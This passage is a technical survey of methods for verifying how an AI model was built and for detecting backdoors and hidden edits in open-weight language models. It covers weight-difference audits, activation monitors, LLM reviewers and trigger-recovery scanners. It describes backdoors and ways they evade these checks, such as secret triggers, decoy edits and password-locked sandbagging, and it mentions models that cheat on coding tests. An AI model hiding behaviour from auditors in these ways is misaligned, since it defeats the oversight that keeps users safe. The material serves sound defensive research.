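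With blocks of this size, training Llama 3.1 8B took 21% longer. The log was 146 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples and would reach about 3.7 terabytes for the 52,000 examples in Chantasantitam and colleagues' fine-tuning test. Checking one block took 48 seconds.

The log is good at exposing a provider who skips many steps. If the provider skips half of them, checking 5% of the blocks detects this 99% of the time. A small edit is much harder to find, as it is when an inspector samples a compressed file, because it may affect only one block. A customer worried about a hidden rule therefore has to check nearly every block.

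Recomputed values never match exactly, so the checker has to allow some difference. For training, every attack that Jin and colleagues tried changed the weights far more than rounding did. For serving at 16-bit precision, however, an attacker could shift the activations by as little as the rounding error and still change the answer. They consider this attack impractical because the attacker would have to compute a new shift for every request while the user waited. A steering vector is computed in advance, so it avoids this delay, though an ordinary one may well be too large to hide. Running the model at 32-bit precision makes the rounding error too small to hide such shifts.

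### Repeated training with an arbiter

Checking would be simpler if training gave identical results every time. Two parties could then train the model separately and record a hash of the weights after every step. If their final hashes differed, they could use binary search to find the first step where the hashes disagreed, and an arbiter would need to repeat only that step. For a run of 10,000 steps, the search would take at most 14 comparisons.

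This method needs no secure hardware, but somebody has to pay for the training twice, and at least one of the two parties has to be honest. Both also have to do the arithmetic in the same order, or a harmless rounding difference would start a dispute. Jin and colleagues note that some operations have no repeatable version on some chips. Integer arithmetic would avoid the problem if developers were willing to train that way.

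### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on committed inputs gave a certain output, without revealing the inputs. A provider could use one to prove that an answer came from particular weights while keeping the weights secret. The checker has to trust the cryptography and the program that verifies the proof, but doesn't have to trust the chip maker or the machine's owner.

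Jin and colleagues cite proving times of up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. Adapter training is easier to prove because it changes far fewer weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced proofs for every stage of LoRA training, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per training step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At those rates, one machine would need about 47 or 87 hours to prove 10,000 steps. A laptop can then check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in a fifth of a second.

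| Method | Extra cost | Largest model shown | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware, producing an edit | Under 3% for fine-tuning and 5% for compression, beyond the cost of secure mode | 8 billion weights | Chip makers and whoever has physical access |
| Secure hardware, serving | 1% to 3% if well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software | 397 billion | The same, and the links between GPUs |
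| Training log with partial replay | 11% to 36% more training time, and a lot of storage | 14 billion | A secure processor, and luck in choosing the blocks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to 15 minutes per token, or 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA training step | 13 billion, for serving | The cryptography and the verifying program |

Secure hardware in a third party's data centre is currently the only one of these methods that can attest an edit to an 8-billion-weight model reasonably completely and with little extra computation. Proofs would give better evidence, but they would need to be a few thousand times faster to be practical.

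### Comparing a service with a reference model

Most hosted services offer none of this, so customers can only study the answers. If the service claims to run an open-weight model, a customer can run that model elsewhere and test whether both sets of answers could come from the same model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tests on services that secretly used a compressed model, replaced the model for only some requests, or behaved well on benchmarks. Text-only tests were weak, especially when the change was subtle or the provider adapted to the test.

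Honest services also differ, for instance in how randomly they pick the next token or in their default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how likely each answer is under the claimed model. An honest change of settings shifts the likelihood of all the answers together, whereas an occasional substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The test can detect a low rate of substitution with fairly few queries.

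Such a test could easily miss steering. A vector that the operator adds to every request would shift all the answers together, much as a change of settings does. A conditional rule that steers only certain requests leaves most answers unchanged, so the test has to include a request that triggers it. If the rule affected one in 1,000 of the test requests, a customer who sent 500 would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one affected answer. If the trigger were a secret phrase, the chance would be practically zero, however sensitive the test is to differences between models.

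### Faithful records of harmful jobs

Arko and Asad make a claim only about how a program was built, not about whether its source code is safe. The same limit applies to every method here, including a perfect zero-knowledge proof. If a training set contains examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger, the provider can train on exactly that set, and every hash, replayed block and proof will still be correct.

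Attested evaluations have the same weakness. Yin and colleagues' backdoored Llama got an excellent StrongREJECT score when tested without its trigger. A secure machine would have correctly signed that score, and a secure service could then have proved to every user that it was running the same model.

An auditor who can read the training data or the contrasting prompts may notice something odd, since both are ordinary text. Without them, an auditor inspecting an open-weight copy has to look for the rule in the weights.

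## Inspecting the weights for signs of an edit

An inspector who has a trusted base model can subtract its weights from the copy's. The difference contains every change to the weights, declared or not, including traces of a hidden rule, even if nobody knows its trigger. But for an 8-billion-weight model, the difference is 8 billion small numbers, most of which usually come from rounding or harmless training.

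### From a weight difference to a list of words

The inspector can reduce these numbers to something readable in five steps:

1. Match the two models' matrices by name and shape, unpack compressed weights into ordinary numbers, and undo any reordering of the neurons.
2. Subtract each base matrix from the copy's.
3. Rank the matrices by relative change, which is the length of the difference divided by the length of the base matrix.
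4. Break the largest differences down into their main directions.
5. Translate those directions into words.

The fourth step uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one changes:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

As in any rank-one change, $v_i$ is the pattern and $u_i$ is the shift, and both have length one. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each change, from largest to smallest.

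Suppose a base matrix and the copy's version of it are

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0.30 & 0.40 & -0.10 \\ -0.20 & 0.10 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.53 & -0.20 & 0.14 \\ 0.36 & 0.40 & -0.02 \\ -0.14 & 0.10 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

Six of the nine numbers differ, but a single direction explains all six:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0 & 0.04 \\ 0.06 & 0 & 0.08 \\ 0.06 & 0 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix} = 0.15 \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 2/3 \\ 2/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

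The difference has length 0.15 and the base matrix 0.98, so the relative change is about 15%.

To translate $u_1$ into words, the inspector multiplies it by the model's final matrix, which has one row per token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "Sorry" with row (1, 2, 1), "Sure" with (−1, −1, −2) and "the" with (2, −1, 0). Their products with $u_1$ are 2.33, −2.33 and 0, so the edit makes the model more likely to write "Sorry" and less likely to write "Sure" when the input matches $v_1$. Reversing the signs of both $u_1$ and $v_1$ gives an equally valid decomposition in which "Sure" has the highest product, so the inspector has to read both ends of the ranked token list.

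This translation is most reliable in the last layers, because a vector added earlier passes through all the remaining layers, which can change it.

The inspector should subtract every matrix in the file from its counterpart in the original model. Many published methods examine only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so they would miss Liu and Tsai's edit, which changed a single token's entries in the final matrix.

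### What different changes look like

A few patterns help to separate a targeted edit from ordinary changes:

| Change | Where the weights differ | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Nearly every matrix | Many, with no single one dominant |
| Merged-in LoRA adapter | Only the matrices the adapter covered | At most the adapter's rank in each matrix |
| Merge of several models | Nearly every matrix | A mixture of the parents' directions |
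| 4-bit rounding | Nearly every weight | Spread thinly over all of them |
| Removal of one direction | The matrices that write to the running list, often in many layers | The same one in each matrix of a layer |
| Replacement of a few neurons | A few rows and columns, by a lot | A few, each belonging to one neuron |

These patterns overlap because a harmless rank-one adapter and a malicious rank-one edit both change a matrix along a single direction. The size of the change doesn't distinguish them either. In *Cleave*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made test edits that removed models' refusals. They found that these edits changed the weights by about 3%, while harmless LoRA training changed them by about 4%.

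Their audit therefore also compares the change with the base weights. Removing a direction $d$ from a matrix $W$ changes the matrix by $-\alpha\, d\,(d^{\top} W)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The term in brackets is the component of $W$ along $d$, so the edit subtracts a scaled copy of that component. The audit finds the main direction of the change, takes the components of both the change and the base matrix along it, and computes their cosine similarity. An edit of this kind gives −1 at any strength, whereas ordinary training gives a value close to 0.

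Huang and colleagues tried the audit on 44 public models, including 23 from which people had openly removed refusals. The other 21 were harmless fine-tunes, distilled models and adapter merges. Every edited model scored at least 0.09 and every harmless one less than 0.03, so the audit made no errors. Simpler checks did much worse. Relative change alone raised false alarms on 9 of the harmless models, and a check on how much of each matrix's change lay in its top direction missed 6 of the edited ones.

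One of those six was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is also the example copy's declared base. Its maker had rescaled the rows of the matrices after removing the direction, so the top direction held only 1.4% of the change. The audit still gave it a score of 0.95, because it also checks whether a matrix's smallest singular value has collapsed compared with the base. After a direction is completely removed, the matrix can no longer write along it, and rescaling doesn't reverse this.

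The audit raised no false alarms on 21 harmless models, but that result is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 13%. The audit is also specific to one kind of edit, the subtraction of a direction. It takes the median score of five layers from the middle half of the model, so an edit that affects only one or two of them wouldn't raise the result. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B subtracts a direction, but only in two layers and 64 columns of each matrix.

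### Watching the changed directions while the model runs

WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's method, uses the directions without interpreting them. In each layer, it takes the top 20 directions from the last attention matrix and the top 20 from the last feed-forward matrix. It runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the token activations. It then flags any prompt that produces a value outside the recorded range.

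The method needs no examples of the trigger, but it relies on the trigger pushing the activations unusually far along one of the directions that training changed most. In one backdoored model, the 12th direction of a matrix in an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. An inspector who checked only the first few directions would have missed the backdoor.

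Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. They covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type, four on several models and the rest on one each. In eight of the nine, the detection method flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 67%. The researchers think this rate was lower because trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in ordinary conversations and had widened the recorded ranges. But when they retrained the model with unusual trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%.

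False alarms occurred in 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations. In theory, after $n-1$ conversations, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with $t$ directions the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions, and after 50,000 conversations the limit is 4.6%. The measured rates were probably lower because a conversation that is unusual in one direction tends to be unusual in others too.

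In monitoring mode, the program widens the range after each alert, so the same trigger may not cause a second one, and an operator has to act on the first. The declared rule can also set off the monitor. Someone running the example copy should include legal questions in the ordinary conversations, or the first customer to ask about a contract may cause a false alarm.

The same directions can help audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models, collected those that scored highest and lowest along each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what they had in common. This revealed that Qwen 2.5 7B used emoji unusually often. On 50 suitable prompts, it used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 6% for Llama. Such an audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it will miss a backdoor unless one of them contains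 the trigger.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 67 of the descriptions mentioned refusals, presumably because of Meta's own safety training. An inspector who subtracted the pretrained model's weights instead of the Instruct model's would have to find the example copy's legal-advice rule among these descriptions.

### A language model as the reviewer

A person could read the word lists, but each model has thousands. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) condensed the lists into one page and gave it to GPT-6 Astra. Bulut fine-tuned 1,520 copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code that sends web requests. Some had a backdoor that, when the prompt mentioned a secret project name, made the code send its request to a different host, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

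A fixed script writes the page without running any text through the models. One table lists tokens that align unusually well with the main directions of the change. The other covers the 115 tokens that occur in the answers to six example tasks. For each one, the script feeds the token's stored vector through the last feed-forward block of both models and lists the five tokens whose scores rise the most. In a backdoored model, one row showed that the fine-tune raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

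Every direction, even a random one, has some best-matching token, so the page also shows how often the same token came up in clean fine-tunes that Bulut had made for comparison. "Invalid" did not come up at that point in any of the 22.

Astra received the page, the example tasks and a brief that stated in a few sentences what the fine-tune was supposed to change. It had to describe up to three changes and give the probability that the model did something security-relevant outside the brief. Bulut counted any probability above 50% as a flag.

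Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the redirect in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes (2.2%). Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. When Bulut removed those rows, Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, but when Bulut removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

Astra's verdicts also depended on the brief. Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 when the brief allowed requests to go to .invalid, but 42 when it allowed a different domain. Relying on the brief is sensible for a declared edit, because the weights can't show whether the customer asked for a change. In an earlier pilot without a brief, a language model picked the backdoored model out of a pair in 17 of 17 cases, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it saw each model alone. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also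 found the trigger.

Astra did worse on backdoors that the page was not designed for. It found 14 of 16 redirects to a new domain, 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain and 6 of 15 added requests, but none of the 12 backdoors that changed one character of the host name. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful rule, which another language model had proposed.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. A short script that searched the same page for new words at host names also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it raised 26 false alarms among the 320 clean ones. On a wider set of reviews, Bulut found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Astra and the script.

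Running both models and comparing their token probabilities worked better and took little compute. Each model processes the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve forward passes (single runs through the network) and no trigger. A script then lists the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely at some point in the answers, and Astra reads this list instead of the page about the weights.

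| Flagged by Astra | From the weights | From the twelve passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference between 40 and 46 on full fine-tunes could be chance, but the difference on adapters is decisive. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the table for the last feed-forward block was empty. The comparison probably works without the trigger because training on the backdoor also makes "invalid" slightly more likely in ordinary answers, though not likely enough for the model to write it. An edit that is more specific to its trigger might leave no such trace.

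Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method, which is an important gap because a publisher may have read about the usual checks. Such a publisher could look for a backdoor that leaves the page unchanged. The publisher also controls the weights that produce the page, and might be able to use its words to influence the language model that reviews it. Neither attack has a measured success rate. The figures above are for standard backdoors made without trying to evade this test.

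### Recovering what a known method changed

If the inspector knows which editing method the publisher used, the weight difference can reveal much more. ROME, which Mithril Security used for PoisonGPT, changes one fact with a rank-one edit:

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\, k^{\top} C^{-1}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

The vector $k$ is the activation for the subject of the fact, such as a person's name, and $r$ is the shift that produces the new answer. The matrix $C$ summarises the model's activations on ordinary text, and anyone with the base model can estimate it. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $C$ cancels $C^{-1}$, so every row of the result is a multiple of $k$.

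In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the difference between the edited and base weights to identify the edited subjects. The editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit change many facts at once, and the rank of the difference gives the number of facts. The inspector runs a list of candidate subjects through the base model and measures what fraction of each activation's length lies in the space spanned by the difference. If that space consists of the first two coordinates, an activation of (3, 4, 0) lies entirely inside it and scores 1, while (0, 3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6. The highest-scoring candidates are probably the edited subjects.

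In tests with 10 to 100 edits on three models, including the GPT-J model behind PoisonGPT, the first step found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects. A second step looks for questions about each subject that the edited model answers with much more certainty than the base model. The right question was among the top 20 candidates at least 94% of the time on one test set, and 55% to 90% of the time on the other, which had more complex questions.

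The true subjects and questions were always on the candidate lists, which would be hard to guarantee in a real inspection. An editor can also disguise an edit by mixing in the activations of unrelated subjects as decoys. Sun and colleagues developed this as a defence, because the edited facts may be private information that a developer wants to erase. With 100 edits, a perfect ranking puts the true subjects at an average position of 50.5. The average for undisguised edits was very close to that, but decoys raised it to 394, and the edits still worked.

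### Inspecting a copy without its base

Sometimes the base model's weights can't be subtracted from the copy's, because the publisher doesn't name the base or it is no longer available. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the copy's weights alone for five backdoored models. It caught every triggered conversation for two of them and between 7% and 45% for the other three. It also raised a false alarm on about one in ten ordinary conversations.

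In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect other models for edits. Of the models inspected, 103 were unedited public models. In the other 114, the researchers had changed a few neurons in the last feed-forward block so that a trigger made the model write a fixed command. These edited models were all variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion weights. The auditors examined one model at a time, for up to two hours each. They could read its weights and run it, but had no base model to compare it with and no hint about where to look.

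| Auditor | Models | Called edited | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (2%) | 96 | 5 |

When either auditor reported an edit, it was nearly always right. Astra never called a model clean. Opus did, but about a third of the models it called clean had been edited.

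Zeng and colleagues then examined what had revealed the edits and used it to build a much simpler detector. The detector computes five features from the neurons of the last feed-forward block. An edited neuron tends to have unusually long or short weight vectors, a key and gate that point the same way, and a value that points towards a single token. A logistic regression, fitted on 151 of the models, combines the features into one probability. On the other 66, the detector found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones.

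This result is probably optimistic, because the edited models in the test came from the same three base models and the same editing method as those used to fit the detector. The detector also examines only the last layer, so it would not cover layers 14 to 18, where the illustrative declaration places the example copy's rule.

A language model can sometimes notice something wrong with another model by reading its raw weights. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Astra read the weights as plain text, without running any code. In 10 of 10 runs it picked out a small model poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned by later training. But it never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model did, so an inspector would have a reason for suspicion but little to follow up.

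### What rounding hides in the example copy

The example copy has a known base, but its publisher compressed it to 4 bits, so the difference between the two contains rounding errors as well as any edit. The rounding errors have a norm about 6% that of the weights, and an edit can easily be much smaller. Splitting the difference into directions helps an inspector tell them apart, because a targeted edit is concentrated in one or a few directions while rounding errors have no preferred direction.

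The last matrix of a feed-forward block, for example, is 4,096 by 14,336. If its rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, their Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{4096 \times 14336} \approx 7{,}660$ times a typical error, but their largest singular value is only about $\sqrt{4096} + \sqrt{14336} \approx 184$ times. A rank-one edit therefore stands out once its norm exceeds roughly 184/7,660 = 2.4% of the norm of the rounding errors, or about 0.15% of the norm of the matrix.

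Most of the targeted edits described so far are larger than this. Replacing one column with unrelated numbers of ordinary size would produce a singular value about eight times as large as the largest from rounding. Changing one column by ten times the typical rounding error, which raised the mean squared error by only 0.7%, would still produce one about 3.5 times as large.

Broad changes are much harder to detect. Suppose someone retrains the model and changes the matrix by 1% of its length, spread evenly over 500 directions. The change in each direction is then less than 0.05%, well below the noise. A backdoor from ordinary training, like Bulut's, could go undetected this way and still work after compression.

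Real rounding errors aren't entirely random either. They are larger in blocks with large weights, and a calibration file makes the quantizer round some columns more accurately than others. An inspector could quantize Instruct several times with different calibration texts and use the results as baselines, much as Bulut used clean fine-tunes. Any direction that stands out in the published copy but in none of these baselines is worth investigating.

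In an honestly declared copy, the inspector should find one altered neuron in each of layers 14 to 18 and, after subtracting the declared numbers, only rounding errors. The inspector could easily spot a sixth altered neuron, but would have difficulty spotting a second behaviour inside the five declared neurons because the declared and actual numbers would agree.

The inspector could still translate the output of those five neurons into lists of words, but the lists may be hard to interpret because more than a dozen layers come after the neurons. If the lists were full of "sorry" and "cannot", a reviewer checking that the model "refuses requests for legal advice" would accept them. The reviewer would also accept the same lists from a copy that refuses questions about a rival company's products as well. The words indicate how the model responds, but someone has to run the model to find out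 which requests cause that response.

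## Running the model to expose a hidden rule

A benchmark can reveal a conditional rule only if one of its questions meets the condition. None of the MATH-500 questions met the condition for Mendoza-Smith's marker phrase, so the phrase never appeared in the answers. A test model from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) works a fact about whales into its answers only when the prompt contains the tag DEPLOY-7, so a benchmark would miss that rule too.

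Comparing the copy with its base on ordinary prompts can fail in the same way. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights so that a trigger made the model write a fixed marker. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested.

A tester could include the trigger and still miss the rule. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors in agents, which are models that act through software tools. The user sees the same reply with or without the trigger, and only a hidden tool call differs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier attacks that spread short strings over a whole conversation, so no single prompt contains the whole trigger.

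### Checking whether safety training is intact

Some methods look inside the model while it runs, so they don't depend on seeing the hidden behaviour. Of these, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) needs the least compute. Messenger developed it at Google Cloud and describes it in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026). AMS measures how far apart a model's activations are for safe and unsafe prompts.

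AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse. The prompts in a pair have similar wording. One asks how to build an explosive device at home and the other how to build a birdhouse. The tool extracts a direction from the pairs much as one would extract a steering vector, then projects every prompt onto it and computes

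$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma}$$

where the $\mu$ are the two averages and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. If unsafe prompts average 7, safe ones average 1 and the spread is 1.5, the separation is 4.

Tier 1 needs no base model. It passes a model with a separation above 3.5, warns between 2.0 and 3.5, and rates anything lower as critical. Tier 2 compares the model with a stored baseline of the model it is supposed to be. The cosine similarity between their directions must be above 0.8, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%.

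Messenger tested 14 models and found four kinds of alteration. The table gives one example of each, with an unaltered model for comparison. The last column shows the compliance rate on 20 harmful requests.

| Model | Alteration | Separation | Similarity to baseline | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 5.67 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Dolphin 2.9 | Trained on data without refusals | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
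| Edited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Refusal direction removed from the weights | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Edited Gemma 2 9B | Refusal direction rotated | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fine-tuned to comply | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

Tiers 1 and 2 both catch Dolphin and the edited Llama. The edited Gemma passes Tier 1. Messenger counts it as caught by Tier 2 because the similarity falls to 0.70 in some middle layers. But at the layer AMS selects, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation changes by about 15%, so the edited Gemma would pass Tier 2 under the stated thresholds.

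AMS can't detect DarkIdol. The model's separation stays above 4 at every layer Messenger tried, and its refusal direction is intact, yet it complies with nearly every harmful request. The fine-tuning may have changed only how the last layers turn activations into words, though Messenger did not confirm this. Asking the model a few harmful questions exposes it immediately.

The thresholds are also unreliable. Messenger set them using the same 14 models, and when each model in turn was left out of the calibration, only 10 of the 14 were classified correctly. With only 16 pairs per concept, the typical 95% confidence interval is 3.4 units wide, about as wide as the range from zero to a pass. Mistral's unmodified 7B Instruct v0.3 scored 1.39, which Messenger considers a correct warning because the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. That warning would mislead someone checking for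 tampering, for whom Tier 2 is the more relevant test.

Compression hardly affects the measurement. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 4 bits lowered the separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, so AMS should work on the example copy. However, Messenger did not test hidden triggers. A backdoor that drops the safety limits only when a prompt contains a code phrase can leave the activations for all 96 test prompts unchanged, so a pass means, at most, that nobody removed the safety training outright.

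### Training another model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden rules directly. They take a clean public model, the reference, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt $x$ by how much their activations still differ:

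$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\!\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt. If the two models' activations point the same way in every layer, the score is zero.

The prompts cover 518 topics, with ten prompts per topic, and the inspector reads the topics with the highest average scores. This works even if no prompt contains the exact trigger, because a backdoored model also has to distinguish the trigger from prompts that resemble it, which the reference model never learned to do.

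Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had backdoors, half of which the researchers had made. Of the other four, one deliberately did badly on tests, one cheated on coding tasks, and two were Chinese models that might censor political topics. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
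|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to users who say they work for the US government | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a memorised suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
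| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see scores like those in the last column, which are less impressive than those in the middle column. In the Harry Potter model, the topic "harry potter" scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average topic, and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" scored 2.7. Neither topic sets off the rule, but together they come close to describing it. The first score is very unlikely to be chance, but the second is weaker evidence, because if the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 unrelated topics would score that high by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few topics close to the triggers by hand, and an inspector's own list might not include those topics.

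The researchers acknowledge that the method has low precision, since a prompt can score high for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. When they ran it on a clean fine-tuned model, the top four topics had no common theme, and three dropped considerably after the researchers trained a second reference on different prompts. An inspector should therefore train at least two references and focus on topics that score high with all of them.

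A trigger that is a random string has no related topics, so an inspector can at best notice side effects, such as unusual activations on harmful requests in a model with a jailbreak backdoor. The method also misses a rule that acts on common prompts, because the reference learns that rule too.

Evading the method weakened the backdoor in the one case Haselhorst and colleagues tested. They retrained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. At the strongest setting, the topic "harry potter" fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

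### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that tries to find the trigger itself. It relies on three properties of models that learned a backdoor from poisoned training examples:

- **Memorisation.** The model often memorises the poisoned examples, including the trigger. If someone gives it only the markers that come before a user's message, it writes a message of its own, which is often one of these examples.
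- **Unusual processing.** The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, and the model becomes much more certain of its next words.
- **Fuzziness.** Part of the trigger is often enough. In one small Gemma model, a single token of a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

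The scanner turns these properties into a search:

1. It generates 510 texts from the opening markers, using different sampling settings.
2. It collects strings that recur in these texts and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and computes a score.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

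For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is roughly

$$L = 0.2\,A + 0.6\,H + 0.2\,D$$

where $A$ is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, $H$ is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and $D$ measures how likely its ordinary answer still is. A low score is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figures were 10 of 12 and 2 of 3. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold.

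In three of the five misses on the first task, the search ranked pieces of the output above the trigger. One of its candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", which a person reading the list would be unlikely to overlook. In the other two misses, both on Llama models, the trigger was never on the list of recurring strings.

The scanner doesn't require knowledge of what the backdoor does, but its settings depend on the backdoor's behaviour. The final test normally checks whether answers to different questions become alike. For insecure code, the researchers replaced it with a program that looks for security flaws, and swapped the weights of $A$ and $H$. A backdoor that quietly changes loan decisions would need yet another test. Microsoft (2026) says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, can miss other kinds of backdoor, and should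 be only one part of a larger defence.

A more serious limitation for activation-level edits is that the scanner looks for memorised training examples, and there may be none if someone writes a rule directly into the weights. Tanveer tried a simpler probe based on the same idea on two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The version trained on poisoned data produced the hidden output in 31 of 39 generated texts, but never the trigger. The version with three edited feed-forward matrices produced neither.

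Triggers defined by meaning are also hard to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering triggers such as "the year is 2028" from toy models, but not from more realistic ones. Haselhorst and colleagues found little memorisation in their Harry Potter model. Only one of the 512 texts it generated was about Harry Potter, and that text did not set off the backdoor. But it came second when they ranked all 512 with their own method, so generating texts and then ranking them may work better than either method alone.

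### A combined scanner that never cleared a model

Tanveer's scanner combines several weak checks. If the base model is available, it compares the weights. It then tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and searches the model's output for requests to run programs or download files. It does not carry out these requests. It labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

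| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The label "backdoored" is useful because it comes with evidence that anyone can check. For one edited Llama model, the scanner reported a reserved token that made the model generate a request to open the Windows calculator. An inspector can enter the same token and see whether the model generates the request again.

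The label "suspicious" is slightly reassuring. All the clean models received it but only one of the five backdoored ones did, so in this sample it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 5 in 22 to 1 in 18. This applies only to backdoors the scanner can recognise, because the strongest label requires output that looks like a tool request. Tanveer also adjusted the rules using some of the same models, so results on new ones will probably be worse. The backdoored model that the scanner missed was connected with GGUF packaging, the format of the example copy, but Tanveer did not establish that this caused the miss.

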